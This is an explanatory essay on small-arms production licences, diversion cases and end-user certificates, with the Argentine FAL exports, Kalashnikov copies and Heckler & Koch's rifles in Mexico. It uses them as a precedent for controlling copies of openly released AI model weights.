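# Small-arms controls as a precedent for controlling copies of released AI model weights

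## How small arms are controlled, and what releasing a model's weights means

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and use, such as pistols and rifles. Light weapons, such as mortars and shoulder-fired missiles, are heavier or need a small crew. Since the 1960s, the owners of small-arms designs have let foreign factories build the weapons, and states have used licences, certificates, serial numbers and treaties to try to keep some control over what those factories make.

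Developers of artificial intelligence now face a question that also arises with small arms, which is what anyone can still control once other people can make copies. A trained AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers, stored in files, that contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, and many developers publish theirs for download.

### A rifle from design to battlefield

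FN Herstal, a Belgian arms company, owns the design of the FAL, a 7.62 mm military rifle. By 2006 factories in Argentina, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States were building it under licence, according to *Multiplying the Sources*, a chapter in the 2007 yearbook of the research group Small Arms Survey. The Argentine case illustrates how most of the controls work and how they failed.

The first control is the production licence, which lets a foreign company or state manufacture a weapon on conditions agreed with the design's owner. The owner hands over drawings, manuals and often machine tools, sometimes a complete plant, and its engineers may train the licensee's staff. In return it usually takes a fee or a share of revenue. The contract can limit how long production runs, how many weapons the factory makes and who may receive them. Venezuela's licence for a Russian rifle, for instance, ran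 for ten years and capped output at 25,000 rifles a year.

According to the chapter, however, know-how "cannot be taken back" once it has been taught, whatever the clauses say. Withdrawing a licence after relations sour therefore makes little practical difference. Much depends on the second control, an export licence for the technology itself, which the design owner's government grants or refuses. According to the survey, good practice is to refuse the drawings and machines to any state that would be refused the finished rifles.

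Once the factory is running, each weapon should get a marking that identifies it. The International Tracing Instrument, which UN member states adopted in 2005, calls for the maker, the country of manufacture and a serial number, plus the country and year of import where possible. It also sets minimum periods for record-keeping: 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 for the rest, including imports and exports. (The Argentine shipments described below came a decade or more before the instrument.)

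The rifles then go to an army. Most licensees mainly want to supply their own forces, but licences are expensive and exports help to pay for them. New rifles also replace old ones, which may then end up elsewhere. Germany has tried to prevent this by asking buyers, where it can, to destroy the weapons that a new consignment replaces.

Re-export is where the Argentine case went wrong. A state that exports arms normally asks for an end-user certificate, a document in which the recipient says who will use the weapons and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. Between 1991 and 1995 President Carlos Menem signed three decrees authorising exports of arms and ammunition that Argentina had made under licence. The certificates named Panama and Venezuela. The goods, including 10,000 small arms of FN design and ten million rounds, ended up in Ecuador, which was then fighting a border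 clash with Peru. Weapons from these exports also surfaced among the warring parties in Yugoslavia. (The survey does not say which models were in the shipment. The FAL is the only FN rifle in its list of Argentine production, alongside a pistol and a machine gun.)

This is diversion, the movement of arms from their authorised holder or destination to an unauthorised one. The paperwork was complete, with a company licence, a presidential decree for each export and a certificate naming a lawful buyer. But the survey treats the affair as one that a government deliberately arranged or facilitated, and a certificate gives little protection against the state that is supposed to check it. FN could not help either, because according to the survey it is virtually impossible for a design owner to control who finally receives the weapons, even where a contract restricts exports.

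The last control, tracing, starts when somebody finds a rifle. Investigators read its marks and work out whether it became illicit in their own country or came in from abroad. If it came from abroad, they ask other states to search their records and follow the weapon from its maker or latest import to its last legal holder. IANSA, an international network of groups working against gun violence, explains in its 2021 briefing *Towards BMS7* that the aim is to find the point at which the weapon became illicit, and that a weapon without a marking can't be traced. A successful trace may lead to a prosecution or close a smuggling route, but it doesn't recover the other weapons in the shipment.

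### Company licences and government authorisations

"Licence" here can mean either a contract between companies about the use of a design or a government's authorisation to manufacture or export weapons. A weapon may be covered by either kind without the other.

In the 1990s the German company Heckler & Koch won a contract to replace 350,000 Turkish army rifles, with production in Turkey. The German government delayed authorising the deal because of Turkey's human rights record and its conflict with the Kurdish minority. The Chinese manufacturer NORINCO, by contrast, has produced one of FN's pistols without a licence from FN, but Small Arms Survey thinks it plausible that the Chinese state approves of such copying or at least tolerates it. A backyard gunsmith copying the same pistol would probably have neither a licence from FN nor the state's approval.

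An unlicensed copy is a weapon made from someone else's design without a valid licence from the owner, whether the licence expired or never existed. The factory making it may or may not be breaking its own country's law. Whether a weapon is licensed is also a poor guide to the danger it poses, since a fully licensed factory can supply weapons for a war, as Argentina's did.

### A model from training to download

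A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by calculating with its weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on an enormous number of examples. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Using the finished model, called inference, is far cheaper.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, went through most of the possible stages of release within two weeks. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3* for the German site KIberblick, Z.AI presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. In the company's own results, it scored 54.4 on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Vetted security partners first examined the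 model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through servers and, on 28 August, published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite this as an example of staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Three of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct. The order of events still matters, because Z.AI could have changed its mind during those two weeks.

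On 28 August, GLM-5.3 became an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, though licence conditions may apply. Most such models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developer does not release the training data and code. Z.AI's licence lets users run the model on their own machines, alter it and sell services based on it. Only organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

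After release, some users typically fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data at a small fraction of the original cost. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging several sets of weights or compressing one. Others host the model, running the weights on servers and selling access. The download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), has instructions for local use and a link to hosting providers. Hosting is likely to matter for a model this large, since Cornelißen puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop.

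A model's size can help authorities control it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. But this is only a partial barrier. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, and people without that skill can then download it.

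Open release is one of four ways in which outsiders may come to use a model, and each leaves the developer with different powers.

| How outsiders get the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a provider's servers | The provider | Refuse or ban users, watch for misuse, change or withdraw the model |
| Weights shared with chosen partners | The developer and the partners | Choose the recipients and bind them by contract |
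| Open release | Anyone who downloads them | Set licence terms, offer updates, ask websites to remove copies |
| Leak or theft | Whoever obtained them, and perhaps soon anyone | Take legal action, ask websites to remove copies |

Sharing weights with chosen partners looks most like licensed production of a rifle. The recipient gets everything needed to make more, and the owner relies on a contract. A leak differs from open release mainly in that the developer didn't agree to it and may not have prepared safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that security at some companies was too weak to stop sophisticated attackers.

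Server access is the tightest of the four arrangements, but it also has a gap, because a developer can train one model on the outputs of another without access to the other's weights. This technique, called distillation, is roughly like reverse engineering in the arms trade, where a manufacturer takes a rifle apart to learn how to build one.

No one can recall a model's weights after an open release. Websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the files can keep and share them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party to shut it down. Licence terms still formally apply, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that they are often so hard to enforce that governments should worry more about who can technically get the weights.

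The strongest controls on weights apply before release. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, or choose a narrower form of access. A government can require an export licence before weights go abroad, but the published-information exclusion in US export law exempts most technology and software already made public. Later controls apply to the websites that distribute copies of the model and the companies that host them. It is also possible in principle to trace a model to the earlier model it came from, with the help of a fingerprint, a natural or planted property that makes copies and derivatives recognisable.

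### Nuclear comparisons and the case for small arms

Researchers looking to arms control for AI precedents have mostly turned to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 English-language works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Hatz judges nuclear models to be dominant, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, and cites two wider surveys of governance proposals in support. The count of 43 is not itself evidence that nuclear comparisons outnumber others, because the search was limited to nuclear comparisons.

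The 43 works fall into four groups. The first covers the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists tried secrecy and governments discussed handing the bomb to an international body. The second borrows ideas about deterrence and rivalry. The third proposes institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The fourth, which is newer, takes lessons for domestic safety rules from the regulation of nuclear power.

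Critics reply that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the objection overlooks much of the analogy's purpose. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also contains warnings, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

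That defence seems right, but it doesn't cover open weights. Nuclear control depends heavily on guarding scarce physical material, and several AI proposals copy that logic by restricting advanced chips. One study in Hatz's review concedes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Someone who downloads a trained model doesn't need the chips required to train it.

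Small arms may be the closer precedent for controlling copies of released model weights. No comparable body of research supports this comparison, so it has to draw directly on the records of small arms and released weights. Small Arms Survey's *Small Arms, Big Business*, a chapter from its 2001 yearbook, counted more than 600 companies in at least 95 countries making small arms, including some that only make parts or fill cartridges. The technology is mature, and new companies face few technical obstacles to entering the market. Copying is also routine, and most military rifles come from producers that acquired the technology from someone else.

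Small arms and open-weight models also both have lawful civilian uses. The same chapter put civilian and other holdings in the United States at roughly one weapon per resident, and most production worldwide had moved to private companies. A government that controls rifles therefore has to deal with lawful owners and commercial sellers as well as armies, and it cannot treat every rifle as illegal. The difficulty is greater with open-weight models, because hospitals, universities and small firms have good reasons to run them.

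Training a leading model from scratch is more like building nuclear weapons than making guns, because few organisations can afford to do it. The history of nuclear controls is probably still the better guide when the concern is a single catastrophic event. Small-arms controls are a more useful precedent for the narrower problem of controlling designs that their owners have already shared.

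## The Kalashnikov rifle: Soviet production licences and the copies that outlived them

The Kalashnikov, or AK, is an automatic rifle that the Soviet designer Mikhail Kalashnikov developed in the 1940s. It has few moving parts and is simple to operate. By 2006 at least 82 countries had the rifle or a close relative in their state arsenals, and factories in at least 14 were making versions of it, according to the Control Arms campaign briefing *The AK-47* (2006). *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles* (Jenzen-Jones, 2017) estimates that factories worldwide had made at least 76 million, more than 40 per cent of all self-loading rifles ever produced for armies.

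Many of those factories started with a licence from Moscow. The licences set strict conditions, and what happened to those conditions after 1991 is a good test of how much control a production licence gives a design's owner who has lost other means of pressure.

### What the Soviet licences required

The Soviet Union granted production licences as a form of military aid, according to Small Arms Survey's 2007 chapter. Only its closest allies got them, and an ally first had to buy a large number of the same weapons from Soviet factories, a practice Russia has kept. Governments rather than companies settled the terms, in letters annexed to military cooperation agreements. Most licences were royalty-free, though Libya was one of the few licensees that paid.

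Every Soviet licence agreement limited production to the licensee's own needs and banned exports to third countries without Soviet permission. Licensees also needed permission to modernise the weapon, and some licences ran only for a set period. Members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, could, as an exception, pass licensed weapons to one another as part of the alliance's industrial cooperation.

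Dependence on Moscow presumably did more than the letters themselves to hold licensees to these terms. A government that relied on the Soviet Union for its security had good reason not to undercut it over rifle exports.

That dependence ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's own forces bought fewer weapons, so its arms industry came to rely mainly on exports, just as surplus rifles from old Soviet and allied stocks were flooding the market. Former licensees also began exporting, so Russia was competing against the same rifle made in factories that Moscow had equipped for its allies.

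### Bulgaria's rifles for Iraq

Bulgarian State Arsenals obtained its Kalashnikov licence while Bulgaria belonged to the Eastern Bloc. The licence expired around 1999, but the company kept making the rifles because it still had the machines and the knowledge.

In 2003 the US administration in Iraq invited bids to supply small arms to the new Iraqi army. A Bulgarian company won with an offer of 40,000 Kalashnikovs at about $65 each, roughly $2.6 million in total. Small Arms Survey puts the price of a Kalashnikov production licence at $6 million to $10 million, so a new licence would have cost more than the whole order brought in, though it would also have covered other orders.

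Russia held that former licensees were violating their agreements with the Soviet Union if they exported Kalashnikovs without Russian approval. It opened talks with them, including all those in Eastern Europe. They generally agreed to pay royalties but refused to make their exports depend on Russian permission, because Russia was competing for the same customers and a veto would have given it an unfair advantage.

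The Iraqi sale involved unlicensed production but not diversion, which makes it nearly the reverse of the Argentine one. The Bulgarian factory's licence had run out, but the buyer was the authority that had openly asked for the rifles. Argentina's rifles were made in a properly licensed factory and ended up in a war that the paperwork concealed.

### Sub-licences, redesigns and copies of copies

Even during the Cold War, the design spread beyond the Soviet Union's first circle of allies, sometimes with Moscow's consent. With Soviet permission, Bulgaria passed on Kalashnikov licences to Algeria and Tanzania, Hungary to Malta and Mozambique, and Romania to Zimbabwe. The export condition worked as intended in these cases, since the licensee asked and Moscow consented. But each permission also gave the know-how to another government.

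Other transfers went ahead without the original owner. Small Arms Survey documents several cases in which a second country acquired a design and a third then acquired it from the second:

| Original design | Second maker | Third maker | Basis of the second transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Kalashnikov rifles | Bulgaria | Algeria, Tanzania | Sub-licence with Moscow's permission |
| Soviet Kalashnikov rifle | China, as the Type 81 | Bangladesh | Chinese licence for a design China had copied |
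| Soviet DShK heavy machine gun | China, as the Type 54 | Pakistan | Chinese licence for a design China had copied |
| US M16 rifle | China, as the Type CQ | Iran | Unlicensed copy of an unlicensed copy |

The Iranian rifle shows that a design's owner may have little to do with later copies. The American company Colt owned the rights to the M16. China's NORINCO copied it without a licence, and Iran's state arms maker then copied NORINCO's version, so Iran needed neither Colt's drawings nor an American rifle to take apart.

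In Bangladesh the position is odder, because its factory does have a licence. The licence came from a company that had itself copied the design, so the rifles are licensed in one sense and not in another. (It can also be hard to tell from a found rifle which of these factories made it, which is a problem for tracing.)

A manufacturer can also change a few parts and argue that the result is a new weapon that needs no licence. According to the survey, the Kalashnikov is the classic case of minor modifications sold as new designs. Croatia's APS95 rifle, another example, draws heavily on the Israeli Galil, with some local changes, including one to the optical sight. The Galil in turn uses the main working parts of the AK-47, as Control Arms points out, so the Croatian rifle is two steps away from the Soviet one. South Africa's R4 is also a copy of the Galil, and the survey could not establish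 whether Israel had licensed it.

The line between a copy and a new design isn't always clear. Jenzen-Jones refers to nearly 200 variants, copies and derivatives of the AK, and the total of 76 million includes derivatives with substantial changes, such as the Galil. Some of these changes are improvements. The Soviet condition on modernisation had covered such changes, but like the export condition, it depended on licensees continuing to ask for permission.

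### How much production is unlicensed

Small Arms Survey tried to count licensed and unlicensed weapons production worldwide, using information up to the end of August 2006. It listed 212 cases, each roughly one weapon model that a company in one country makes to a design from another. The list includes pistols, machine guns, missiles and ammunition. It shows 52 countries making weapons to designs from 17 countries.

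The researchers classed a case as licensed only if a source explicitly called it licensed, and as unlicensed only if a source used a term that clearly ruled out a licence, such as "unauthorized copy". They classed all other cases as unclear.

| | Licensed | Unlicensed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | 121 (57%) | 51 (24%) | 40 (19%) | 212 |
| Soviet and Russian designs | 22 (27%) | 33 (40%) | 27 (33%) | 82 |

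The count is only as reliable as the earlier published sources on each weapon. Russia, which had a commercial interest in the claim, says that most of the old Soviet licences have expired. If that is right, many of the 27 unclear cases probably belong with the unlicensed ones.

The 82 cases also include weapons other than Kalashnikovs. Only 21 involve rifles or carbines, while 20 involve machine guns and 36 involve light weapons, including shoulder-fired missiles that some former licensees kept making. The cases are also counted without regard to quantity, so a workshop counts the same as a huge state arsenal.

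The 51 unlicensed cases were unevenly distributed. China was the acquiring country in 17 of them, and only one of the 24 foreign designs it was making was clearly under licence. By contrast, foreign factories mostly had licences for the German designs they made, and 27 of the 52 acquiring countries had no unlicensed production. Sharing a design therefore doesn't inevitably lead to unlicensed copying, which was most common where the licence had rested on a political alliance that later collapsed, or where the state receiving the design probably tolerated copying.

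Estimating the number of rifles takes more guesswork. The survey knew the production volumes for ten licensee states. Assuming that a production run lasts 15 to 20 years, it worked out an average of 9,600 to 10,500 weapons a year per licence. It then multiplied this by the 55 cases on its list that involved military rifles, assault rifles and carbines:

- Low estimate: 55 × 9,600 = 528,000 a year
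- High estimate: 55 × 10,500 = 577,500 a year

After rounding, that gives 530,000 to 580,000 rifles a year. Earlier editions of the survey had put world production of military small arms at 700,000 to 900,000 a year. On those figures, manufacturers that had acquired the technology from someone else were making about 60 to 80 per cent of the total. (If the world total also includes pistols and other small arms, the share for rifles alone would be higher.)

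Only 35 of the 55 cases were definitely licensed. Another 14 were unlicensed and 6 were unclear, and the calculation's weak point is its assumption that these 20 matched the average output of licensed factories. If they made half as many rifles each, the total would fall to about 430,000 to 470,000. If they made twice as many, which seems possible with China among the copiers, it would rise to about 720,000 to 790,000, which is most or all of the survey's estimate for the whole world. The chapter itself calls its figure rough. The figure supports the claim that acquired designs account for a large share of production, but it doesn't establish the size of that share with much precision.

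Newer work hasn't replaced this estimate. Small Arms Survey's *Producers of Small Arms, Light Weapons, and Their Ammunition* (2014) repeated the range of 530,000 to 580,000, and Jenzen-Jones's 2017 paper cited the 60 to 80 per cent again. The new estimate in the 2017 paper is of the total number of AKs ever made. It combines published production figures, where they exist, with guesses based on factors such as the size of a country's army. The paper also lists other estimates of that total, which range from 30–50 million in 1986 to 150 million in 2013.

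Jenzen-Jones, relying on Russian sources, put production at about one million AK-type rifles a year. According to Izhmash, the Russian company that makes the Kalashnikov, Russia made only 10 to 12 per cent of these and the rest were unlicensed copies.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey's numbers, since one million Kalashnikovs a year would exceed its estimate for military small arms of every type. Civilian rifles may explain part of the gap. But Izhmash was also campaigning against foreign copies at the time, so it had a strong reason to make them look numerous. Jenzen-Jones also cites a 2013 estimate that about half of all AKs produced by 2009 were unlicensed. Probably nobody knows the annual figure to within a few hundred thousand.

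### Russia's attempt to regain control

Talks over royalties were part of a wider Russian effort. The government merged several arms-trading bodies into one export agency, Rosoboronexport, which reviewed the old Soviet licences and began asserting Russian manufacturers' rights.

Nobody had patented the Kalashnikov before 1997, half a century after its invention. From that year, Izhmash obtained patents valid in 14 countries, including China, Hungary, Poland and Romania. According to Izhmash, its application in Bulgaria was still pending when Small Arms Survey published its chapter in 2007.

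These patents could do little about existing copies. Patents aren't retroactive, so Izhmash could protect only its later modifications, not the original AK-47. They also expire, usually after 20 years, so the earliest have presumably lapsed. And they have force only in countries that recognise and enforce them.

Jenzen-Jones gives an older example of that last problem. In the early twentieth century, Spanish law voided a patent if its owner didn't start production in Spain within three years. The big foreign arms companies had no factories there, so Spanish firms legally copied their pistols. During the First World War, the French army bought hundreds of thousands of these copies.

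Russia's most ambitious move was to try to broaden the definition of "illicit" manufacturing. At a 2006 meeting to review the Programme of Action, UN member states' 2001 agreement on the illicit trade in small arms, Russia argued that the term should include manufacturing without a licence or under an expired one. Mikhail Kalashnikov promoted the idea in person and said it would help keep guns out of the wrong hands. Under that definition, Bulgaria's rifles would have become illicit weapons even though the factory and its customers had not changed.

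A year later, the survey still found no universal rule that explicitly governed licensed production. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had moved closer to the Russian view in 2002, when they agreed that unlicensed manufacture of foreign small arms was inconsistent with their guidelines. But enforcement is the responsibility of the state where the factory is located, which may lack the capacity to act or may prefer to keep the jobs and the weapons.

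According to the survey, a Russian win on every point would have done little to curb proliferation. Enforcing property rights might reduce the number of weapons made, but it doesn't determine who receives them. In 2002, according to Control Arms, a trafficking network used false Nigerian end-user certificates and fake flight plans to move tens of thousands of AK-type rifles from Serbia to Liberia, in breach of a UN embargo. A Russian licence for the factory wouldn't have stopped that shipment, but export checks might have.

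The argument is convincing about royalties, because a factory that pays Russia a fee for each rifle can still sell to anyone. It is less obviously so about the export veto, which would have let Russia refuse a sale. But Russia wanted the veto largely to protect its own sales, and it would have limited proliferation only when Russia chose to use it for that purpose. Kalashnikov had elsewhere put the responsibility on governments, which "must control their production and export". That view is closer to the survey's position than to a campaign for royalties.

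Property rights sometimes give an owner a remedy, at least against a licensee that answers to a court. In 1941 the Swedish company Bofors licensed the US Navy to produce its 40 mm gun, under a contract that specified production "for United States use". The United States then supplied some of the guns to its allies. In 1957, long after the war had ended, a US court ordered it to pay Bofors, but the ruling had no effect on where the guns had gone.

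Rifles also last a long time. International troops in Afghanistan captured worn but working Kalashnikovs made in the 1950s. Even a complete halt to unlicensed production would have left tens of millions of rifles in circulation, many of them made before the dispute began.

### Newer licences in Venezuela and India

Russia has continued to license Kalashnikov production. Armenia began assembling the AK-103, a modern version, in July 2020 at a plant that can assemble up to 50,000 rifles a year, according to Forrester's *Armenian assault rifle factory begins production*. The Venezuelan and Indian projects are larger and have had very different results.

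Venezuela ordered 100,000 AK-103s in 2005 and agreed on licensed production the following year. The US government feared that rifles from the new factory would reach rebels in neighbouring Colombia, but the factory was long delayed. Rifle production was to start alongside a new cartridge factory, and builders laid that factory's foundation only in 2009, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Built a Cartridge Factory in Venezuela*. MercoPress (2024) lists causes of the later delays, including US sanctions, the Covid-19 pandemic and a series of corruption scandals.

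In July 2025 Rostec (2025), the Russian state corporation that owns Rosoboronexport, announced that the first phase of the cartridge factory was complete, with a capacity of up to 70 million rounds a year. Sputnik's *Russia to Launch AK-103 Rifle Assembly Plant in Venezuela* (2025) reported that rifle assembly was still only a plan at the time. If the ten-year licence ran from 2006, it had expired about nine years before the announcement. Sanctions and mismanagement held back Venezuelan production far more than the licence terms did.

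The proposed terms are looser than the Soviet ones in at least one respect. A Russian official quoted by MercoPress said the rifles were mainly for Venezuela's security forces, but that production for third countries was "not excluded" and needed further study.

India's factory, at Korwa in Uttar Pradesh, has got much further and makes the AK-203, another recent version. It belongs to a joint venture set up in 2019, in which India's state ordnance board took 50.5 per cent, the Kalashnikov company 42 per cent and Rosoboronexport 7.5 per cent, according to the defence publisher Janes. The licensor therefore owns almost half of the plant, whereas the Soviet Union licensed its allies' factories without owning a share of them.

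A dispute over royalties delayed the deal for two years. India refused to pay a fee for each rifle that would have made local production more expensive than importing from Russia. The two sides eventually replaced the royalty with an undisclosed payment for the technology, Janes reported. In December 2021 India's defence ministry signed a contract for 601,427 rifles, and the army received a first batch of 35,000 in 2024. According to Janes, Russia transferred the technology in phases under the contract, so the factory began by assembling imported kits and gradually took over more of the manufacturing.

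*From Kalashnikov To Sher* (Sharma, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the factory could source all 180 parts of the rifle, and the steel and other materials for them, within India. It was preparing ten of the fully Indian rifles for army trials, ahead of bulk production of about 530,000. Deliveries are due to begin by April 2027, according to IANS's *India making rapid strides in defence sector self-reliance* (2026), and the plant aims to finish a rifle every 100 seconds at peak production. The contract runs to 2032, but the chief executive told IANS that the venture planned to finish a year early (*Indigenous AK-203 'Sher' ready for army induction*, 2026).

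If it keeps to that schedule, the factory will make about 100,000 rifles a year, roughly ten times the average that Small Arms Survey assigned to each licence in 2007. One plant of this size would noticeably change an estimate based on 55 average plants.

The switch from kits to local parts matters for control as well. As long as a factory assembles kits, the licensor can stop production by not sending any more. This is a form of control that works without a court or a cooperative foreign government, and Russia would still have it over a Venezuelan plant that depended on Russian kits. It has given it up in India. (There is a loose parallel with AI models: a factory that needs kits is a bit like a customer who uses a model through the developer's servers, while one that makes every part itself is more like someone who has downloaded the weights.)

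Russia seems relaxed about the consequences. An earlier Russian licence to India, reported in 2004, was stated to be for supplying the Indian army and law enforcement. Rosoboronexport's *Indo-Russian joint venture starts manufacturing Kalashnikov AK-203 assault rifles for Indian Army* quotes the agency's director general as saying that the new venture "will be able to export its products to third countries". A Soviet licensee would have needed Moscow's permission for such sales. Russia now stands to profit from them as a part-owner, so it has less reason to refuse.

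## Heckler and Koch's G3 and G36 rifles: what end-user certificates secured

The Soviet Union could put pressure on allies that depended on it, but the German company Heckler & Koch had much less leverage over the foreign factories that built its rifles. The company relied on contracts, and the German government relied on written promises from buyers.

Foreign factories began making Heckler & Koch's G3 rifle under licence in 1961, and several later exported the company's weapons. Thousands of the newer G36 rifles reached Mexican states that the German government had meant to exclude, which led to a criminal case. The court records show in unusual detail how effective an end-user certificate is.

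### The G3 and its licensees

The G3 became the German army's standard rifle in 1959 and kept that role for much of the army's history. Small Arms Survey (2002) put worldwide production at seven million or more. By 2007 Heckler & Koch had licensed manufacturers in 15 countries to make it. Six are now NATO members: France, Greece, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Turkey. The other nine are Brazil, Mexico, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Myanmar, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines.

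A licence on its own is only a permission. The factory often came from a second German company, Fritz Werner, which belonged to the state until 1990 and built arms plants in countries including Iran and Saudi Arabia. It supplied the machines and the technical knowledge as one package. According to the 2002 survey, the recipient countries regarded the plant and the know-how as more important than the licence. An owner who cancels a licence therefore takes back the less valuable part. (Much the same is true of the licence on an open-weight model, since the user already has the files.)

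Licensing contracts usually limit quantity, duration and recipients. They can also set quality standards and require the licensee to share any improvements. Some licensees pay a fixed amount per weapon and so have to report how many they have made, which presumably also helps with control.

Export clauses are the most contested part of a production licence. Competition law in developed countries has accepted reasonable limits on where a licensee may sell, but developing countries have objected that such limits stop them earning foreign currency. The G3 contracts are confidential, but Heckler & Koch officials have said that the agreements with states such as Turkey and Iran gave no right to re-export. In 1982 the German government adopted a rule that it would approve licensed production only for the licensee country's own needs, with exceptions after consultation. Most G3 licences date from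 the 1960s and 1970s, before that rule.

Iran's licence dates from a 1966 deal with the West German government. The Iranian factory reportedly made about 145,000 G3s a year before the 1979 revolution and perhaps 50,000 a year afterwards. BAE Systems, the British company that owned Heckler & Koch at the time of the 2002 survey, said the Iranian agreements for the G3 and the MP5 submachine gun were no longer valid, but Iran went on making both. Iran also reportedly supplied 50,000 G3s to Sudan in 1991, which would have been about a year's output.

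Turkey's state arms maker, MKEK, had made the G3 since 1967. In January 1998 it signed an $18 million licence agreement to make 200,000 of a newer Heckler & Koch rifle, the HK33, to replace the army's G3s. Reports at the time said MKEK would keep making the G3 for export, which meant finding foreign buyers to replace the Turkish army.

Small Arms Survey listed reported exports of Heckler & Koch weapons by eight licensees, including Greek sales to Libya and Burundi and Pakistani sales to Bangladesh, Kenya and Myanmar. Some of these exports may have had German permission, but the German government refused to say, for instance, whether it had approved a Turkish sale of submachine guns to Indonesia. Without such answers, outsiders cannot tell permitted exports from breaches. Pakistan's state factories also helped Iran, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Sudan develop their own small-arms production.

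### What the buyer signs, and who checks it

An end-user certificate is meant to bind the buyer's government as well as its factory. Under German export principles from 2000, officials could license exports of war weapons only if the buyer's government certified that it would not re-export them without prior authorisation. The same requirement applied to equipment exported for licensed production. Officials also had to use strict standards to judge whether the buyer's country could control its exports.

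According to a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2021), Heckler & Koch's customer in Mexico was a branch of the defence ministry, which bought the weapons centrally and resold them to the states for their police. Mexican authorities issued the end-user certificates. The company attached them to its applications for two German licences, one from the economy ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and one from the export office, BAFA, under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act.

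End-user certificates usually name only a country. The Mexican ones also named the states whose police would get the weapons, because the German Foreign Office expected human rights violations in some other states. In the certificates, Mexico promised that the weapons would stay in the country and that it would not re-export them without German consent. Both German offices trusted the information in the certificates when they granted the licences.

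If the promise is false, the exporting government can do little to the buyer except complain or refuse the next sale. It can also prosecute people under its own jurisdiction who lied to get the licence, and in the Mexican case that meant the exporter's staff.

### The G36 rifles in Mexico

In February 2019 a Stuttgart court found that 4,219 assault rifles, two submachine guns and 1,759 magazines had gone to the Mexican states of Jalisco, Chiapas, Chihuahua and Guerrero, according to AP's *Germany*. The end-user certificates had left out all four states. DW reported in *Heckler & Koch's illegal arms deal with Mexico* (2019) that the attackers who killed six Mexican students, and probably another 43 whose bodies had not been found, almost certainly used some of these rifles.

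German officials used the certificates to check Heckler & Koch's exports, but the Mexican authorities had chosen the states named on them arbitrarily, at the prompting of people working for the company. In January 2007 the company's team leader for Mexico and its sales agent there went further and planned to tell the buyer which states to name, picking ones that would not worry the Foreign Office.

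BGH (2024), the court's final ruling, describes a different deception in the first shipments. In June 2005 Heckler & Koch agreed to sell Mexico 2,020 rifles. The buyer cancelled, but the team leader concealed this and used the contract's paperwork to obtain the export licence. The certificates for the new contracts named no states, and German officials would not have accepted them. In May 2006 the company shipped 1,000 rifles under the licence, and 928 of them ended up in two states that the Foreign Office considered problematic.

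The prosecution covered five licence applications. The two people convicted were a former sales manager and a former clerk.

| Application | What was wrong | Outcome for the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2005: 2,020 rifles | The contract behind it no longer existed | Too late to prosecute the manager; clerk acquitted |
| May 2006: 370 rifles | The certificate bore no relation to actual need, but BAFA never saw it | Both acquitted |
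| August 2006: submachine guns and accessories | The company told the buyer which states to name | Both convicted |
| June 2007: rifles and submachine guns | The certificate named only states that raised no concern | Both convicted |
| May 2008: more rifles | The certificate again listed the wrong states | Clerk convicted; the manager had left |

The court gave the manager a suspended sentence of 22 months and the clerk one of 17 months, and acquitted three other defendants. According to AP, the court regarded the team leader and the sales agent as the main players, but the team leader had died and the agent did not attend the trial.

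### Why the certificates had so little legal force

Prosecutors wanted convictions under the War Weapons Control Act, which makes it a crime to export war weapons without a licence. They argued that the ministry's licences referred to the company's applications, so the attached certificates limited the sale to the states they named.

The Federal Court of Justice rejected this in 2021. The licences named only Mexico as the destination, and the weapons had gone to Mexico. The list of states had been a condition for getting a licence but had not become part of it. Heckler & Koch had therefore exported the weapons with permission, even though its staff had obtained that permission by deception.

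The court held that a licence obtained by fraud is unlawful but stays valid until the authorities withdraw it, rejecting the view of some German lawyers that it should count as no licence at all. Parliament had expressly treated fraudulent licences as missing ones in several other laws, including the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, but not in the War Weapons Control Act. Judges could not fill that gap, because German criminal law forbids them to extend an offence by analogy.

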